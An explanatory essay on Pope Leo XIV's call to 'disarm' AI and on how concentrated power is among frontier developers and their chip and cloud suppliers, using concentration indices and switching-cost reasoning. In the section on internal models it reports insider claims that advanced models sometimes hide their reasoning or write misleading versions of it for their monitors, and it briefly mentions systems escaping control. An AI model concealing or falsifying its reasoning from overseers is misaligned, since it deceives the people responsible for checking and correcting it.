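# Who can disarm dual-use AI? Concentrated power among frontier developers and the limits that could be enforced

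## What it means to "disarm" AI

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV called for artificial intelligence to be "disarmed", by which he meant freeing it from the race for dominance and from monopoly control without rejecting the technology. He used the word in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, and in the speech presenting it. An encyclical is a papal letter, one of the highest forms of teaching in the Catholic Church. *Magnifica Humanitas* concerns the power that comes with a technology built by a handful of companies and used by hospitals, schools, armies and police forces.

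### The companies and their suppliers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, three American companies make the strongest publicly available models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it.

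All these companies are at the end of the AI stack, the chain of inputs that runs from minerals and electricity through chips and cloud services to models. To train a model, a developer passes huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, wired together in a data centre, and adjusts the model's parameters to improve its output. The chips and the computing power they supply are usually called compute. A developer can own its compute or rent it from a cloud provider, as OpenAI has from Microsoft.

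Different companies and countries control different parts of the chain. Nvidia makes the leading AI chips, with Amazon and AMD as challengers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the market for rented data-centre capacity. A few countries make the machines used to produce advanced chips. According to *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in 2023 in restricting sales of these machines to China, and China retaliated by restricting its exports of rare earth materials. A government with no power over a developer may still be able to restrict one of its suppliers.

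### Two senses of "dual-use"

The term "dual-use" comes from export control. In the narrow sense, an item is dual-use if it serves both civilian and military purposes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology, uses the term this way. In the broader sense, anything that can do both good and serious harm is dual-use, whether or not it has a military use. American rules on pathogen research follow the broader sense and cover work that might affect public health, crops, animals or the environment as well as national security.

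Lawmakers have not agreed on which sense of "dual-use" fits AI. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, applied the label to general-purpose models because they might replicate themselves, or help someone develop biological weapons, exploit software flaws or deceive the public. The European Union's AI Act covers some of the same risks but does not use the term.

Software flaws are the clearest example. A model that is good at finding them reads a program's code for places where unexpected input would make the program misbehave, then writes a short test that triggers the fault. The programmer who maintains the software needs that test to confirm and repair the flaw, but an intruder can use it to break in. No engineer can remove the skill's use to intruders without also removing its use to programmers, so any control has to address who gets access and whether programmers repair the flaw before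 intruders exploit it.

Both senses matter here. In the speech, Leo mentioned autonomous weapons that humans can hardly govern (Leo XIV, 2026, in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*). He also mentioned algorithms that shut people out of healthcare and jobs based on prejudiced data, but a hospital's or an employer's software would never appear on a list of military goods.

### What Leo asked for

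Leo presented the encyclical at the Vatican on 25 May 2026. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia reported in *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death’* (2026) that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was a guest at the launch. He was an unusual guest for an attack on the industry, but Wagman quotes him in *Pope and Anthropic Agree AI Companies Cannot Govern Alone* (2026) as conceding there that developers' incentives can conflict with doing the right thing.

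Leo's argument starts from ownership in paragraph 95. In a passage that John Plotz quotes in Public Books' *How I Learned to Fear AI* (2026), Leo writes that the main drivers of technology are private and often transnational, with resources "that surpass those of many Governments". This makes their power harder to see and to direct toward the common good. In paragraph 106, Leo proposes the conventional remedy of strong laws, independent oversight, informed users and a political system that does its job. He also defends slowing the spread of AI as a form of responsible care.

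In paragraph 107, Leo turns to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. He argues that alignment is not enough while the handful of people who control the systems also choose the values. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the encyclical paragraph by paragraph (Zvi, in *RTMH*), reads this as a plea for slow committees. It is also a point about power, and it would hold even if every developer had excellent values. Leo adds in paragraph 108 that AI tends to strengthen those who are already strong, and in paragraph 109 he turns to what he calls the new monopolies of AI.

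Paragraph 110 then explains the word "disarm", and three demands emerge from the passage as a whole.

One demand is to end the race for dominance. Leo means a mentality of armed competition that extends well beyond the military, to the contest for better algorithms and larger datasets. Another is to deny that technical power confers a right to govern. Being able to build the system that ranks job applicants or decides which news people see does not give a company the right to decide how a society should do these things. The remaining demand is to free the technology from monopoly control, so that more people can question it, take part in it and benefit from it.

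These demands can conflict. The surest way to end a race is for someone to win it, which would give the winner a monopoly. Breaking up a monopoly may add competitors to the race. People in AI policy have long disagreed about whether to disperse AI or control it, and Leo does not settle the question.

He sets separate, more concrete rules for war: nobody may hand lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to a machine, an identifiable person must answer for each such decision, and states should curb the technological arms race by international agreement. Zvi calls the requirement for a responsible human the encyclical's most actionable request.

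### Disarming, disarmament and regulation

The military word invites confusion with several established policies.

| Term | What it does | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Eliminates or reduces a stock of weapons | Scrapping existing autonomous weapons |
| Arms control | Limits weapons that rivals go on holding | Agreed limits on how armies use AI |
| Non-proliferation | Keeps a weapon from new holders | Denying advanced chips or models to others |
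| Regulation | Sets conditions on a lawful activity | Tests, audits and liability for developers |
| "Disarming" in Leo's sense | Ends the race and the monopoly, keeps the technology | Changing who controls AI and what they compete for |

Disarmament in the strict sense is the furthest from what Leo wants. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, summarizes the 42,300-word encyclical in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* and finds that Leo wants to shape AI, not dismantle it. Arms control overlaps with Leo's rules for war, and states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years.

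Non-proliferation may even conflict with his demand to end monopoly control. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. If such a policy succeeds, it slows one competitor and protects the lead of the others. Ordinary regulation is closer to what he wants, and he explicitly asks for it in paragraph 106. But a regulator can make every developer test its models and still leave the same three companies in control of them.

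### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Leo XIV said at the launch that the Church has long worked for nuclear disarmament because every great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control", and that AI must now be disarmed "in a similar sense". He added that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone.

The comparison with nuclear technology works well as an argument for public control. Nuclear technology is dual-use in the narrow sense, since an enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb. In both fields, competitors go ahead because they expect their rivals to. Frontier AI, like the bomb, also requires bulky physical inputs. Data, algorithms and models are easy to share, but training takes large, expensive, power-hungry clusters of chips, which the Centre for Future Generations argues outsiders might be able to detect in practice.

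The first problem with using the comparison as a plan for getting that control is that models can be copied. A trained model is a set of files. When a state dismantles a warhead, there is one fewer, but a model that a company deletes still exists if a thief, customer or former partner kept a copy. Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it can no longer expect to eliminate every copy. Control over chips can still slow the training of the next model, but it does much less to limit models that have already been trained.

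Mixed use also makes AI hard to disarm. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, which is below 5 per cent in the fuel for most power reactors and around 90 per cent in weapons-grade material. Nobody has found a comparable measure for a model, because the same parameters serve the student and the poisoner. Inspectors can't tell what a chip is used for from the chip itself, either. Several American universities have announced that they hold between 100 and 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, for a time among the most sought-after in the industry, and they use them for academic research. The centre's brief therefore advises against treating every chip as a security concern and favours tracking large accumulations and what their owners do with them. Engineers had proposed chips that report their location and that an authority could switch off remotely, but the chips on the market in 2024 could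 do neither.

Existing export rules also fit AI badly. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers software for developing weapons but exempts software "generally available to the public". An open-weight model that anyone can download seems to qualify for the exemption, however dangerous it is.

Probably the deepest difference is that states own nuclear arsenals, while companies own frontier models. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons binds states, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear material. A treaty on frontier models would bind governments, each of which would then need the legal means and the will to bind its own companies, including those that supply its armed forces. The division of labour among inspectors is also unclear. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons must act against chemical weapons whether or not AI helped to make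 them, but nobody has settled whether it or an AI regulator should act first if it discovered a model that could help make them.

### Objections

The most common complaint is that Leo names no enforcer. *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (Jacobin, 2026) finds his critique of capitalism "less institutionally specific" than those of earlier popes, partly because he did not continue the broad consultations of his predecessor, Francis. *What Pope Leo Should Have Said About AI* (Compact), which calls for a harsher text, also complains of "an absence of specificity". Others point to the Pope's lack of means to enforce limits. A writer in Inside Story notes that no technology company has its headquarters in Vatican City, and a commentator in The Catholic Herald (2026) doubts that moral appeals will restrain the people who drive AI forward.

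Accounts differ on whom Leo was asking to "disarm AI". Paragraph 110 contains no such instruction to states, though The Next Web's *Pope Leo’s first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology* reports that he explicitly called on them to do it. In the Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026), Maryann Cusimano Love reads him as wanting everyone to take part: citizens, civil society, AI builders, governments and international organisations.

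Leo's defenders answer that he never set out to write a statute. According to an account in the National Catholic Reporter, he makes a more basic claim, that responsibility for what an AI system does must always lead back to a human being. Scheffer adds that much of the encyclical restates existing norms, such as the laws of war and the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. The Vatican also has diplomatic reach in parts of Latin America, Africa and South Asia where the EU's AI Act does not apply. These points are fair, but making them concedes the objection. Accountability requires somebody who can demand answers from the developer and penalize it for bad ones. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft responded to the encyclical with formal expressions of respect, which required no sacrifice from them.

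Zvi welcomes Leo's seriousness about AI but thinks he is wrong about where prosperity comes from. In Zvi's view, Leo treats the economy as a way to create and protect good jobs, distrusts profit, and would rather steer economic activity directly than redistribute the wealth that markets produce. Zvi expects this approach to do great damage, and cites Europe's labour protections as a warning. He also disputes the claim that the gap between nations is widening, and asks how AI differs from earlier technologies if the same reasons for delay would apply to a telephone.

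One of Zvi's readers replied that this is an American's view of a European tradition. *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on which Leo models his own, rejected socialism and defended private property, and the same body of teaching informed the social market economy of post-war West Germany. The reply addresses the label "socialist" but not Zvi's causal claims, which bear mainly on Leo's chapter about work. Someone could accept all of Zvi's economics and still deny that a company's technical lead entitles it to govern.

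The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a more relevant criticism in *The Vatican’s “AI Monopolies” Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026). It argues that there are hardly any AI monopolies, in the antitrust sense, to break up. It notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek thrived after entering a field of giants, that several companies compete in cloud services, and that Nvidia has challengers. It adds that economies of scale and the cost of research may justify concentration where it does exist. ITIF is right if "monopoly" means a single seller, but Leo's complaint is wider. He speaks of companies with "de facto power over the conditions of everyday life", and three competing companies can have that power as easily as one, so market shares alone cannot show whether he is right.

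Another worry is that disarming AI would itself concentrate power. David Sacks, co-chair of the White House's council of science and technology advisers, asked how anyone would stop governments with "sweeping power over AI development" from using it to censor, surveil and control their citizens. MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Warns Against Big Government Control Over AI* (2026) reports the remark with approval; Tech Brew notes that Sacks is also a technology investor. Whatever his motive, the worry applies more strongly to software than to missiles. To stop people from running a model that anyone can copy, an authority must know who holds the chips and what they run on them, and be able to shut them down, which are powers a censor would want.

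Leo has a partial answer in subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that higher authorities should not take over what individuals, families and local communities can do for themselves. *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley* (DiResta, Hale and Patja, 2026) accordingly presents the encyclical as opposed to centralised power, not to technology. ITIF finds it curious, with some reason, that a believer in subsidiarity also wants international rules. But Sacks leaves out the corresponding question about companies. If a few companies already hold this power, keeping governments weak does not disperse it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has himself called AI companies "the next tier of risk" (quoted in Wagman).

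Some critics think Leo worries about the wrong thing. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* argues that because he denies in paragraph 99 that AI systems understand anything, he never asks what people should do once machines surpass them. An earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), did discuss catastrophic risk. If a system could escape everyone's control, it would matter less which company or government had built it. That danger makes it more urgent that someone be able to stop a developer, but recognizing it does not identify who could.

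Leo told his audience that disarming is not enough and that "we must build", and he cited the biblical Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by assigning each family a section. Nehemiah, though, had a royal commission and letters to the governors of the province. In AI, the candidates for a similar role are states, suppliers, customers, courts, voters and the developers themselves. Each has power over some of the others, and the question is who can constrain whom.

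## Technical and economic power: how concentrated frontier AI is

People who call AI a monopoly often confuse technical power with economic power. Technical power is the ability to do things with AI that others cannot do or cannot check. Economic power is the ability to set prices, terms and investment because buyers or suppliers have few alternatives.

A developer that keeps its best model to itself, and sells nothing made with it, has technical power without economic power. Microsoft was close to the opposite case in 2023. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, put its share of spending on generative AI at 30 per cent, second only to ChatGPT's 39 per cent, but Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The difference matters to anyone who wants to limit a developer, because a cheaper rival weakens a company's control over prices but does not help a regulator inspect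 a model that the company has never released.

### How far ahead the leaders are

In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare models' answers to their requests. The leaderboard works like a chess ranking. If one model is Δ points ahead of another, the probability that a user prefers its answer is

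P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 rating points, which implies that it would win only 55 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. It led the original GPT-4 by 154 points, which implies a 71 per cent win rate. OpenAI had improved a lot on its earlier model, but its rivals had nearly kept up.

Those models are long obsolete, but followers still catch up, and the Chinese developers remain only months behind. One reason is distillation, in which a follower sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The answers contain some of what the leader paid to discover, such as how to break a hard problem into steps, so the follower acquires part of the skill for the price of the requests and a cheaper training run. The copy is usually weaker, especially on tasks the requests did not cover.

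An open-weight release saves followers even more, because they get the model itself and can train it further without paying for the original training run. Meta released its Llama models this way. Korinek and Vipra give a commercial explanation: Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving a model away cost it little, and as a latecomer it had no better way to become relevant in the market.

Both routes depend on someone releasing a model or its answers, so neither works against a model used only inside the company that trained it.

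### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies now have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills, a reporter at the news site Axios, heard this from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They also said many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely.

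This testimony is anonymous, and nobody quantified the gap. Some of the insiders want the companies to stop training new models, so they have reason to stress how powerful the existing ones are. But the companies have shown some of what these models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

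Mills also heard that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. If so, the developers cannot fully check these models. Outsiders can check them only if a developer gives them access.

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even if that harms its own interests. The choice is difficult for anyone who wants both safety and dispersed power, because withholding a dangerous model keeps it from criminals but also from competitors and independent researchers, while the developer's own staff continue to use it.

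### AI that speeds up AI research

The staff use it, among other things, to build the next model. If a better model helps researchers produce its successor sooner, a lead could grow without any further advantage in money or chips. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for this effect at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team worked on this for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

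METR estimated that after October 2025 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had since March 2024. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many standard tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that these scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

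Other reasonable ways of analysing the same tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. "Twice as fast" is therefore a central guess in a wide range, and the lowest figure would mean little acceleration. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

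If a leading developer's pace doubles and a follower's does not, a six-month lead grows to eighteen months after a year, because the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one. However, METR studied only one company. If OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers are speeding up equally, nobody's lead grows. The assessment supports the mechanism but does not show that Anthropic is pulling away.

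The effect is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a pattern of steady progress with a single jump, but that the pattern no longer holds once the internal models are added to the graph. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than outsiders can. The number is loose, but with so much less compute, a customer with access to the same model cannot do everything that its developer can.

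METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Someone worried about a race might welcome that reason, but a company protecting a commercial lead would redact the same things.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement, but readers would need the evidence that Anthropic withheld to settle it.

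### Why costs favour a few large developers

Pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of general data, is expensive, but the developer pays for it only once, however many customers it has. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, costs much less. Each request the model answers then adds a small cost.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. That is $130 per customer with one million customers, or $1.30 with 100 million. Because of this economy of scale, a rival with an equally good model but fewer customers must charge more or lose more money. There is also an economy of scope, because the same pre-trained model can edit text, find errors in code and plan holidays. A company that already has such a model can enter another industry for little more than the cost of fine-tuning.

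The cost of entry also keeps rising. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, spending on compute for frontier systems had grown about threefold a year for 15 years, a rate that amounts to an almost thirtyfold increase every three years. Money alone may not be enough, since advanced chips are scarce. Researchers prefer employers that have these chips, so a company without enough of them will also have trouble hiring.

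Training data is also concentrated. Large technology companies hold searches, emails and videos that nobody else can train on, and publishers have been closing their sites to AI companies. By 2024, 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can generate synthetic data instead, but that takes more compute.

*AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of a draft paper by Korinek and Vipra that the journal later published, warns that the market for the most advanced models may become "extremely concentrated". So far, however, developers have mostly competed for that market. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model in the top three. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in under 20 months.

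Korinek and Vipra compare the result to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of serving one more customer. Sales at that price leave almost nothing to pay for pre-training, so the developer runs at a loss and covers it with investors' money. This makes rich backers as important as customers. Microsoft alone had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. Low prices can therefore be a sign that companies expect the winner to profit later.

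Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, a company one-tenth the size of its rival catches up in two to two and a half years. Such growth cannot last, but it suggests that the market leader has not locked in its customers.

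There is much less competition in compute. A Wells Fargo report put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at 98 per cent in February 2024. One company still supplied about 86 per cent of AI accelerators (chips designed for AI) in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a State University of New York economist's study of concentration along the whole AI stack.

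### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To calculate it, take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market split equally among four firms, each with 25 per cent, scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. A market with only one firm scores 100² = 10,000. Squaring gives large shares extra weight. A firm with 90 per cent of the market contributes 8,100, while the remaining 10 per cent adds at most 100, if a single firm holds it all.

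Dividing 10,000 by a market's score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score. Since 2023, US antitrust agencies have treated a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal-sized firms. The threshold in their 2010 guidelines was 2,500.

Akimitsu's scores, as of July 2026, rise steeply from the models back to the machines that make the chips:

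| Layer of the AI stack | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

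Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor in an AI chip. The largest of their market shares adds about 3,250 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of squared percentage shares, and the two smaller ones add the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC does almost all advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a working chip. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Akimitsu gives no index for AI accelerators, but a share of 86 per cent alone contributes nearly 7,400 points.

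For minerals, which are further back in the supply chain, Akimitsu measures concentration by country instead of by firm. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, which gives an index of 9,804. That figure is not directly comparable with ASML's, because several competing companies could operate inside one country. It is therefore a better guide to the Chinese government's power than to any Chinese producer's ability to set prices.

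Akimitsu compiled these figures from existing sources and published them with the code. The cloud shares come from Synergy Research Group, the memory shares from Counterpoint Research and the packaging share from TrendForce, all market-research firms. The model-use share comes from OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to models from many companies. Each figure is labeled "measured", "derived", "modeled" or "proxy". Measured figures are official counts, such as those for minerals, and derived figures are calculated from measured parts. Modeled figures are documented estimates. A proxy stands in for something that nobody has counted, as cloud revenue does for installed computing capacity.

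When a source groups small firms together as "others", Akimitsu leaves their squares out of the sum, so the scores are minimums. TSMC's 8,100 is the square of its 90% market share, and the true figure is between 8,100 and 8,200. The lithography score of 10,000 is exact because that market has only one seller.

### Do the frontier developers have a monopoly?

Many people claim that a few companies control AI. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) object to models "controlled by a handful of big companies", though several of them work for Martian, which has a commercial interest in directing requests to many different models. The worry extends well beyond interested parties. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts surveyed by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) rated the centralization of power among the five most severe AI risks of the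 next five years.

By the authorities' own measure, the developers have no monopoly. A score of 1,150 is well below 1,800, and it supports ITIF's complaint that there are hardly any AI monopolies to break up. Akimitsu also reports an index based on who produces frontier models, which was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to some 20 equal developers. Only grouping them by country gives a high score, 5,539 in 2026, because almost all of them are American or Chinese. (That figure is provisional and covers just 23 models.)

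But these low scores are weak evidence about technical power. A request to translate a menu counts as usage in the same way as a request to find a flaw in a bank's software. The index of producers has a similar problem because its sample contains 164 "frontier" models for 2025 alone, far more than could have been at or near the highest level of capability. The most serious problem is that a model nobody outside the company can use has a usage share of zero, so the usage figure leaves out the systems that worried the insiders who spoke to Mills.

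OpenRouter is also an unrepresentative sample of the market. Its customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy from a developer under contract. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on the platform in July 2026, but this is poor evidence of their share worldwide. Akimitsu describes the measure as a snapshot of one platform.

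The index treats every firm as independent, so it can understate concentration when one firm has a stake in another. In the spending figures for the end of 2023, ChatGPT had 39 per cent, Microsoft 30 and Google 7, which gives an index of at least 39² + 30² + 7² = 2,470. But Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and was selling OpenAI's model. Counting the two as one supplier with 69 per cent raises this minimum to 69² + 7² = 4,810, almost twice as much.

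In 2024, investments linked AI companies throughout the industry, though the market has changed a great deal since. Korinek and Vipra list Microsoft and Nvidia among OpenAI's investors, and Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, among Anthropic's. Alphabet therefore owned part of Anthropic while Google competed with it. A minority stake is not control, so it would be wrong to add Google's and Anthropic's market shares together, but they may compete less hard than unconnected companies would. Microsoft went further with the start-up Inflection AI, paying $650 million for a licence and hiring its co-founders and most of its staff, which left Inflection nominally separate but with little means of competing.

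Another difficulty is deciding where the market ends. Akimitsu argues that a concentration figure is informative when the analyst draws the boundary where substitution becomes hard, and misleading when the boundary is too broad. That boundary is clear in lithography, since only ASML's machines can print leading-edge chips. It is harder to draw for "model usage" because substitution depends on the task. A cheap open-weight model is a good substitute for Claude or GPT for summarizing an email. It may be no substitute for the hardest security or research work, so an average over all uses may hide a market with only two or three sellers.

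Even a correct concentration score would not show who has economic power, because a firm with a large market share may be unable to raise its price if newcomers can enter easily or if its customers are powerful themselves. xAI's rapid rise suggests that entry was possible in 2023 for someone with enough money, but training costs are growing threefold a year, so fewer and fewer people can afford it.

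A near-monopolist of an input may also have little influence over the price of the final product. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price adds about θ per cent to that cost. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add about 0.1 per cent to the chip's cost. A chipmaker therefore has more to fear from such a supplier refusing to sell than from it raising its price.

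Several of the frontier developers' suppliers are close to being monopolies, but the developers themselves are not, since they compete hard on price and their customers can switch. The developers do have a technical lead that market shares do not capture, especially when they keep a model to themselves.

That lead could still turn into economic power outside the market for models. Korinek and Vipra expect developers to have growing incentives to merge with the companies that use their models, and some of the people Mills spoke to think the best models should stay inside the companies that develop them, with outsiders getting only products built on them. If a developer stopped selling access to its best model and used it to design drugs or write software, it would have no share of the market for models, and its former customers could no longer buy access to the model or distil it. Competition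 authorities would have to look for the developer's power in the markets for drugs and software.

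## Structural power: dependence and the ability to exclude

Structural power is the ability to set the conditions under which others must act, without giving them orders. A developer has this power when its customers can't easily switch to a rival if it raises prices or stops selling a model. This can happen even in a market with ten good competitors.

### Where structural power comes from

The British political economist Susan Strange developed the idea of structural power in *States and Markets* (1988). Ordinary power, which she called relational, lets A get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure* quotes her description of structural power as "the power to decide how things shall be done". Strange traced it to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Frontier developers fit the last of these most closely, since she meant it to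 cover anyone who can limit access to knowledge or set the terms of access. She added that this kind of power may easily lie partly beyond the reach of any state.

Strange was arguing that the United States had not lost its dominance, and her concept is so broad that nearly every large organisation has some structural power. It can't be used to judge how much a particular customer has to fear from a particular supplier. An older book, the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), is more useful for that. It examines how Nazi Germany gained influence over its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe by trading with them. Germany bought a large part of what these countries exported, but the purchases were a small part of its own trade. Ending the trade would have hurt the neighbours far more than Germany, so they had reason to keep Germany content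 even when it made no threat. A ministry is in much the same position if it runs its benefits office on one developer's model and supplies a tiny fraction of that developer's revenue.

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) look at whole networks instead of pairs of traders. Payments, data and goods tend to pass through a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the points that already have the most connections. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared becoming dependent on a private system owned by one New York bank. SWIFT became so central that Iranian banks had no adequate substitute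 when the European Union made it disconnect them in 2012.

A state can use its authority over a hub only if its laws and institutions let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman found that the US government could require internet companies to hand over information, but lacked the domestic laws and institutions to make them cut other countries off.

Their theory is about states, which gain leverage unintentionally from the hubs that companies build for profit. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea for any "actor" that exploits its position in a network, which would include a company acting for its own reasons. AI customers face both risks, because a developer may choose not to serve them or a government may make it refuse.

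A language model is a weaker hub than SWIFT, though. A bank needs the messaging system that other banks use, whereas a law firm can change models without waiting for anyone else. AI customers stay with a model mostly because of the work they have built around it.

### How customers lose their way out

Dependence usually begins when an organisation freely chooses a model because it is good and cheap, at a time when several developers want its business. Over the next year or two, the model becomes harder to replace, because the staff who used to do the work leave or get out of practice and programmers write the organisation's other software to fit the model. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) lists data, workflows, security processes and staff skills among the things a customer adapts to one supplier and would have to adapt again to leave. Rival models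 may also run on the same cloud, so a customer can change developers and still depend on the same cloud provider.

*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) illustrates the shift in bargaining power with the example of a customised machine. Before the buyer signs a contract, many manufacturers may compete for the order. Once one of them has started building, both sides would lose by walking away, so they have to bargain over the gains from continuing. No contract covers every contingency, and the side that has better alternatives or can wait longer gets more of the gains that the contract doesn't allocate.

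A simple formula gives the limit of a provider's leverage over price. Let V be what the service is worth to the customer after paying for it, V′ the same figure for the best rival, and S the cost of switching. The customer will put up with an extra charge of up to

(V − V′) + S

before it leaves. If the rival is just as good, V equals V′ and only S remains. Suppose a hospital group would have to spend €5 million on moving records, retraining staff and testing a new system. Its provider could charge almost €5 million more over the life of the contract, however many equally good competitors it had. Market share appears nowhere in the formula. What restrains the provider is mainly the risk of scaring off new customers, who can still choose.

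Losing the service altogether is worse. If the hospitals lose €200,000 for each day without it and need 90 days to install a substitute, a cut-off costs them €18 million on top of the €5 million for switching. A tested backup that can be running within a week cuts the total from €23 million to €6.4 million, so even a mediocre backup removes most of the provider's leverage.

### From economic to political power

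A company in this position also has reasons to influence the rules it works under. Zingales argues that market power increases both a firm's ability to gain political power and its need for it. A firm can gain influence without bribery, because an official may go easy on it in the hope of a job there later. That hope is realistic only if the firm is likely to stay rich. During the financial crisis, an implied job offer was credible from JPMorgan Chase but not from Citigroup. The need grows because a firm with large profits has more to lose if politicians turn against it.

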